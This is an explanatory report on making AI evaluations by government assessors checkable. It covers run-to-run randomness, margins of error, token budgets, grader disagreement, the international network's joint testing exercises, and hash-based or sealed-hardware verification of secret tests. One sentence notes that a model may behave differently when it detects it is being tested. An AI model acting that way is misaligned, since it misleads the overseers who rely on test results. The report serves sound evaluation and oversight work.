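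Of the ways to check a test, rerunning it requires the most documentation and proves the least, since a badly designed test can give the same wrong answer every time. The international network of state assessors, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), issued its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says testers should record the code version, every setting, and the full output of the tested model and any AI grader. They should also record which company hosted the model, because the quality of the same model can vary between hosts.

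Outsiders can check a finding with their own tests, which requires the least disclosure from the original tester. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, by an outside researcher, applied another organisation's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling about every five months. The researcher published the code and logs, so a doubter could check that second estimate without seeing UK AISI's questions. But UK AISI later found that progress over the past year looked about 60% faster when it gave the models more computing power. Both estimates could therefore have understated the pace of progress because the models had too little computing power.

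### Luck, and the margin of error on 100 tasks

Two honest teams can run the same test on the same model and get different scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 attempts at the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, with the whole test repeated ten times for each set-up. The best and worst of the ten scores for a set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Even at temperature zero, one model scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%, because computers round and group their calculations slightly differently each time. A small early difference can then change the later steps a model takes.

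One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. An assessor worried about hackers should care most about the 52.9%, because a hacker can try again, while a customer who needs reliable software should look at the 15.5%. Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, one model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expenses claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

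The number of tasks limits precision too. Suppose a model solves 83 of 100 tasks. The standard error, a measure of the typical gap between a score like this and the model's true success rate, is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 76% to 90%. A more accurate formula for percentages gives 74% to 89%, the range in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide. If a second model solves 87 of a different set of 100 tasks, the true difference could be anything from 6 points in the first model's favour to 14 in the second's. Narrowing the range for one model to 2 points either side would take about 1,350 tasks.

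That range describes how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. A critic who reruns the same 100 questions should get a score much closer to the original. Suppose the model always solves 70 of them, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 20 about 65% of the time. Its average score will be 83, and fewer than one in twenty pairs of runs will differ by more than 6 points. If the critic's score is 10 points lower, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the two teams should compare their methods.

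### Prompts, computing power and graders

The network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, measured several of these differences in method. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers varied the set-up for two unnamed models on two collections of hacking puzzles, Intercode and the harder Cybench. Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered one model's success rate on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%, though the main statistical analysis found no significant effect from prompts overall. Removing a tool also had little effect because the models worked around its absence, though they used far more tokens. Over ten attempts, each model solved about half of the 79 Intercode tasks on some tries and failed them on others.

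Higher temperature worsened results for only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* identifies it as Model F. One of the two official accounts must be wrong, and because the network did not name the models, an outsider cannot rerun the test to find out which.

The testers also found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes. That result soon became a poor guide to newer models. A year later, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested newer models with much larger budgets. It measured their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most advanced models from about 2 hours to about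 14.

The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in UK AISI's collection of short hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours. But models also did better with larger token budgets on other tests. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on public software tests by about 25%, and no model finished the institute's 32-step simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the institute and the security firm Irregular, which worked together, both found large budgets necessary. The exception was a medical test, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

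An assessor with a small budget can honestly report that a model is harmless when one with a larger budget might find it dangerous. CAISI published its token limits for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a critic who thinks they were too low can at least rerun the public tests with higher ones.

The computers used in a test can also affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to adjust the time, processor and memory limits, and report fewer crashes and timeouts. In the network's exercise, models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may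 have lowered their scores.

Finally, a test's score can depend on who grades the answers. In the network's tests for fraud and leaks of private data, two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases. The choice of grader would change the score by more than 20 points if every disagreement ran in the same direction, but not at all if they cancelled out. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers. But the human grades aren't a perfect standard. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that reviewers in an earlier exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same question again.

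### What happened when governments tested together

The network has published three joint exercises. Their purpose was to improve testing methods, and the participants warned against treating the scores as final judgments of the models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
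| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Tests | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |
| Who ran the models | The three leaders | Singapore and Britain, with partial reruns by Japan and Australia | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

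The 2024 pilot is the clearest case of separate teams giving one model the same test. On the mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

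On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5. The Americans spent longer refining their prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The published margins of error, 0.4 points for Britain and 0.3 for the United States, accounted for chance but not for the choice of prompt, which moved the score by more than 9 points.

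The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards worked in other languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests on different computing set-ups. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers found mistakes in the automated marking, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Most reported results came from a single run in each language, although the testers had first checked a few languages for consistency.

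Nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise, not including the United States, but they did not produce nine independent measurements. They divided most of the work, with some members translating or marking what others had run. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the analysis tools. They found no documented runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The records may be incomplete, and Canada and Kenya may have preferred these roles.

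China is not a member, so the exercises cannot show whether rivals would accept each other's results. They show that disagreements can be settled quickly when both sides share their files. For the mathematics test, that took weekly meetings, shared code and Singapore's willingness to publish its incorrect first score next to the corrected one. American and Chinese teams with the same 6-point gap might have publicly accused each other of bias.

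### Shared software and shared guidance

Reruns are easier when everyone uses the same tools. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so that anyone could read, use and change the code. Inspect sends questions to a model, gives agents their tools, marks the answers and keeps the logs. It comes with many public tests. A Chinese laboratory that suspected a trick in the software could search the code for it. In the February 2025 exercise, the members agreed to use Inspect for the hacking tests, and so spent much less time reconciling results than they had in the pilot.

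Different software can expose mistakes that shared software would hide. The pilot ran on both Inspect and Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, and each team made some of its own choices. If all three teams had used the settings behind Singapore's first score, they would probably all have got about 90% and taken their agreement as confirmation. It makes sense to rerun a disputed test with the same software first, to check the reported number, and then to replicate it with different software.

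The network's 2026 guidance addresses many of the problems found in the joint exercises. It says testers should mark every model's answers by the same rules, but may give each model the prompt that suits it best. They should also keep perhaps 20% to 30% of the questions unseen until the final score, check AI graders against human marks, and compare early results with the developer's scores to catch a badly hosted model. The guidance also recommends preregistration, but its definition only requires testers to approve their plan in advance, not to publish it.

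However, it covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, of agents, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much it helps a human attacker. It would therefore leave out the jailbreak and hijacking tests on which DeepSeek did poorly, as well as UK AISI's simulated network attacks. UK AISI says the members plan to take up agents next.

A common method also has to look neutral. When CAISI (2026) described its work on the network's guidance in February, it said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. A Chinese official could agree with every technical recommendation and still not want to adopt a standard introduced that way.

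### What openness costs

Published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Some testers put a distinctive string of text in their files so that developers can filter them out, but this works only if developers use the filter. Withholding a few questions is not enough either, because a company can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar training examples. ISED concludes that assessors would have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the problem substantially.

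Test questions about biological weapons or hacking can also teach an attacker something, and a record of successful jailbreaks gives an attacker much of what they need to repeat them. ISED suggests describing how testers built and checked a set of such material, perhaps with harmless invented examples, and giving full details only to developers and trusted bodies such as the network's members. This is a reasonable way to prevent misuse, but it withholds the details from the rival government that most needs convincing.

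An outsider can check that two copies of an open model are identical. But when a company keeps its model closed to protect its secrets, customers cannot tell whether the model has changed since the official test. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even a repeatable score may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Checking a secret test

An assessor can prove, without revealing the questions, that it has not altered a secret test. It puts the questions, marking rules and planned settings in a file, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a public formula called a hash function. The result is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the questions.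 The assessor publishes the fingerprint before testing the model. Later it shows the file to a reviewer, or to everyone once the test is too old to be useful, and they run the file through the same formula and check that the fingerprints match.

Software companies have long published cryptographic fingerprints so that customers can check their downloads. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives no fingerprint that would let a doubter check that the centre fixed its tests in advance. Even with one, readers would have to trust that the questions were fair and that the assessor reported the scores correctly. An assessor could also publish fingerprints for twenty tests and reveal only those with the most flattering results. To rule that out, it would have to register every planned test and account for all of them afterwards.

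Releasing a sample of the questions lets critics judge them directly. The assessor should first publish a fingerprint of each question, then let the critic or a public lottery choose which ones to release, since otherwise it could pick the best. If 20 of 400 questions are faulty, a random sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10%, so a sample of this size would probably expose a careless test but miss a single planted question.

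Assessors already mix public and secret tests, and ISED recommends comparing the results. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 60% on secret ones of the same difficulty, it was probably trained on the published ones. But outside critics have to trust the assessor about the difficulty of the secret questions and the model's score on them. The assessor could reduce this problem by sending different parts of the secret test to laboratories in rival countries, much as nuclear inspectors split samples among laboratories. Each laboratory would then learn some of the questions, however.

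A rival's experts could instead inspect the whole test on site. The two governments would agree on a list of experts, who would leave their phones and computers outside. In a closed room they would read the questions, code and logs, pick some runs at random and watch the staff repeat them. They would take away only a short statement in a form both sides had agreed on beforehand, for example that the staff had repeated 30 runs and 28 had given the same result.

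The closest example in AI is the 2024 pilot, in which three friendly governments opened their code and logs to one another. Between rivals, the host would have to trust the visitors not to memorise dangerous material, and the visitors would have to trust that the computer in the room was running the model the host claimed. The visitors could bring their own copy of an open model and check its fingerprint, but they would need the company's help to verify a closed one.

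The most ambitious method would test a closed model with secret questions without revealing the model to the testers or the questions to the developer. It relies on processors with a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

1. The company and the assessor agree on a small program that will run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. They load the program into the sealed area. The chip produces a signed statement with the program's fingerprint, which proves to both sides that this program, and no other, is running.
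3. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the assessor sends its questions in the same way. Only the sealed program can decrypt them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers, releases the agreed scores and deletes everything else.

Cloud companies already sell sealed computing of this kind to customers with sensitive data, but using it between rivals would be much harder. A leading model runs on many chips, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Security researchers have repeatedly broken into sealed processors, especially when they had physical access to the machine, so both sides would want to guard the building. They would also have to trust the manufacturer whose digital signature certifies the chip. Most of the suitable chips are American, which might satisfy a Californian company but not a Chinese ministry.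 The company could also load a weaker or safer model than the one it sells, unless it had published a fingerprint of the real one and someone could confirm that customers were getting it.

Sealing the test would also hide the evidence testers use to find their own mistakes. The network tells testers to read the model's answers, especially the failures, because a misread instruction or a faulty grader may not show in the total score. Singapore's first score in the 2024 pilot, 89.9%, was wrong by more than 6 points, and the teams found out why by reading the logs. A sealed computer would have reported the wrong score with a valid signature. To catch such an error, the two sides would have to rehearse the whole procedure on an open model with published questions, where both could read everything, before sealing the real test.
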